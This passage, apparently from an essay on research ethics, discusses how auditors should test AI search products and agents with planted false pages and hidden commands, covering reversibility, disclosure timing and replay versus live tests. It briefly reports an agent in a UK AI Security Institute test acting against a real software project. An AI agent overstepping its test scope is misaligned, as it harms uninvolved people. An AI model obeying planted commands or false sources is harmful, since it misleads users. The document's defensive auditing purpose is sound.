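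If the auditor tests strangers' agents anyway, the effects should be trivial and fully reversible. For example, the website could record that an agent accepted a warranty, then remove the warranty before charging the user and explain the test on the confirmation page. The auditor should discard names and addresses, and offer to delete the rest of the record. If a test requires the user to pay for the warranty, the auditor should run it on a purpose-built site.

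Agents can also affect people the auditor never meant to involve. In July 2026, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test acted against a real software project. Auditors should limit which websites a test agent can reach and what it can do there, rather than rely on the agent to follow instructions.

### When to disclose, and how much

A provider that learns about an audit while it is running could block the test pages, but if it learns only from the published paper, manipulators will find out about the weakness at the same time. Security researchers usually compromise by finishing data collection, reporting the problem privately and giving the provider a fixed period to fix it before publication. The auditor should stop the test and report sooner if someone begins to rely on a false claim from the test pages, for example by citing it in a medical article.

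A waiting period is more useful for some weaknesses than for others. A provider may be able to block a particular hidden command within weeks, but it can't quickly fix a tendency to accept claims from several false sources that agree. For that weakness, a long delay would keep users uninformed without making them much safer. Publishing sites should also receive a report, since they can close the accounts and look for similar posts. Liu and colleagues describe formal disclosure only to the AI search providers.

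The same researchers give three reasons for publishing their results: vendors already sell this kind of manipulation, defenders need measurements more than manipulators do, and regulators and other researchers cannot judge the problem without evidence. They withheld their article templates and publishing tools. The first reason is fairly convincing, because anyone could buy the service for $14. But it does not apply equally to every detail, because a list of the sites that each product tends to cite would also help a manipulator who lacked the resources to compile one.

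Withholding material also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results. An auditor can publish the questions, the scoring rules, the number and kind of test pages, and the outcome of every run. The full pages can go only to the providers and to researchers who agree to keep them confidential. Commands that still work need more secrecy than false product claims, whose general form is already familiar from advertising.

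### When replay should replace a live test

A live test with false content is easiest to defend when it meets these conditions:

1. Replay, existing campaigns and accurate pages cannot answer the question.
2. A person who believes the false claim will lose little more than a few minutes.
3. The pages make no false claims about real people, companies or products.
4. The publishing site has agreed, or the auditor owns it.
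5. The auditor can remove or correct every page, and has set a date for doing so.
6. The audit has enough topics and a good enough control group to produce a useful answer.

The last condition is partly ethical, since a test that is too weak to show anything still exposes people to false claims.

Auditors can often replace part of a live test by publishing accurate pages and testing false versions only in a replay, where no member of the public sees them. Suppose an auditor publishes an honest review of a real lamp, and the AI product retrieves it in 20% of runs. In the replay, a false version of the review raises the lamp's recommendation rate by 30 percentage points when the model reads it. Publishing the false version would then raise the rate by about 6 percentage points (0.20 × 30). This estimate will be wrong if sites remove false reviews more often than honest ones, or if the consumer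 product treats the page differently from the model in the replay.

Researchers should use only replay, not live publication, for false claims about medicine, investments, elections or emergencies, and for attacks on real people or companies. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech went further and refused to publish any false content.

Others would object that these limits are too strict. Commercial networks already publish hundreds of thousands of promotional articles, so a few dozen temporary pages add very little, and a ban on live tests would leave manipulators knowing more than the public. Gilbert and two colleagues at the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemned the Zurich study, but they do not reject all experiments, as is clear from the title of their statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

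Auditing only harmless topics may give misleading results. AI search may handle cancer treatments much more cautiously than desk lamps, so a live audit of lamps could be weak evidence about the questions on which manipulation does the most damage. Studying false health claims already online would help, although the auditor could not assign them at random. It would be better for the provider to run a replay audit of fake health pages on its own product, with outside auditors choosing the pages and checking the scores.
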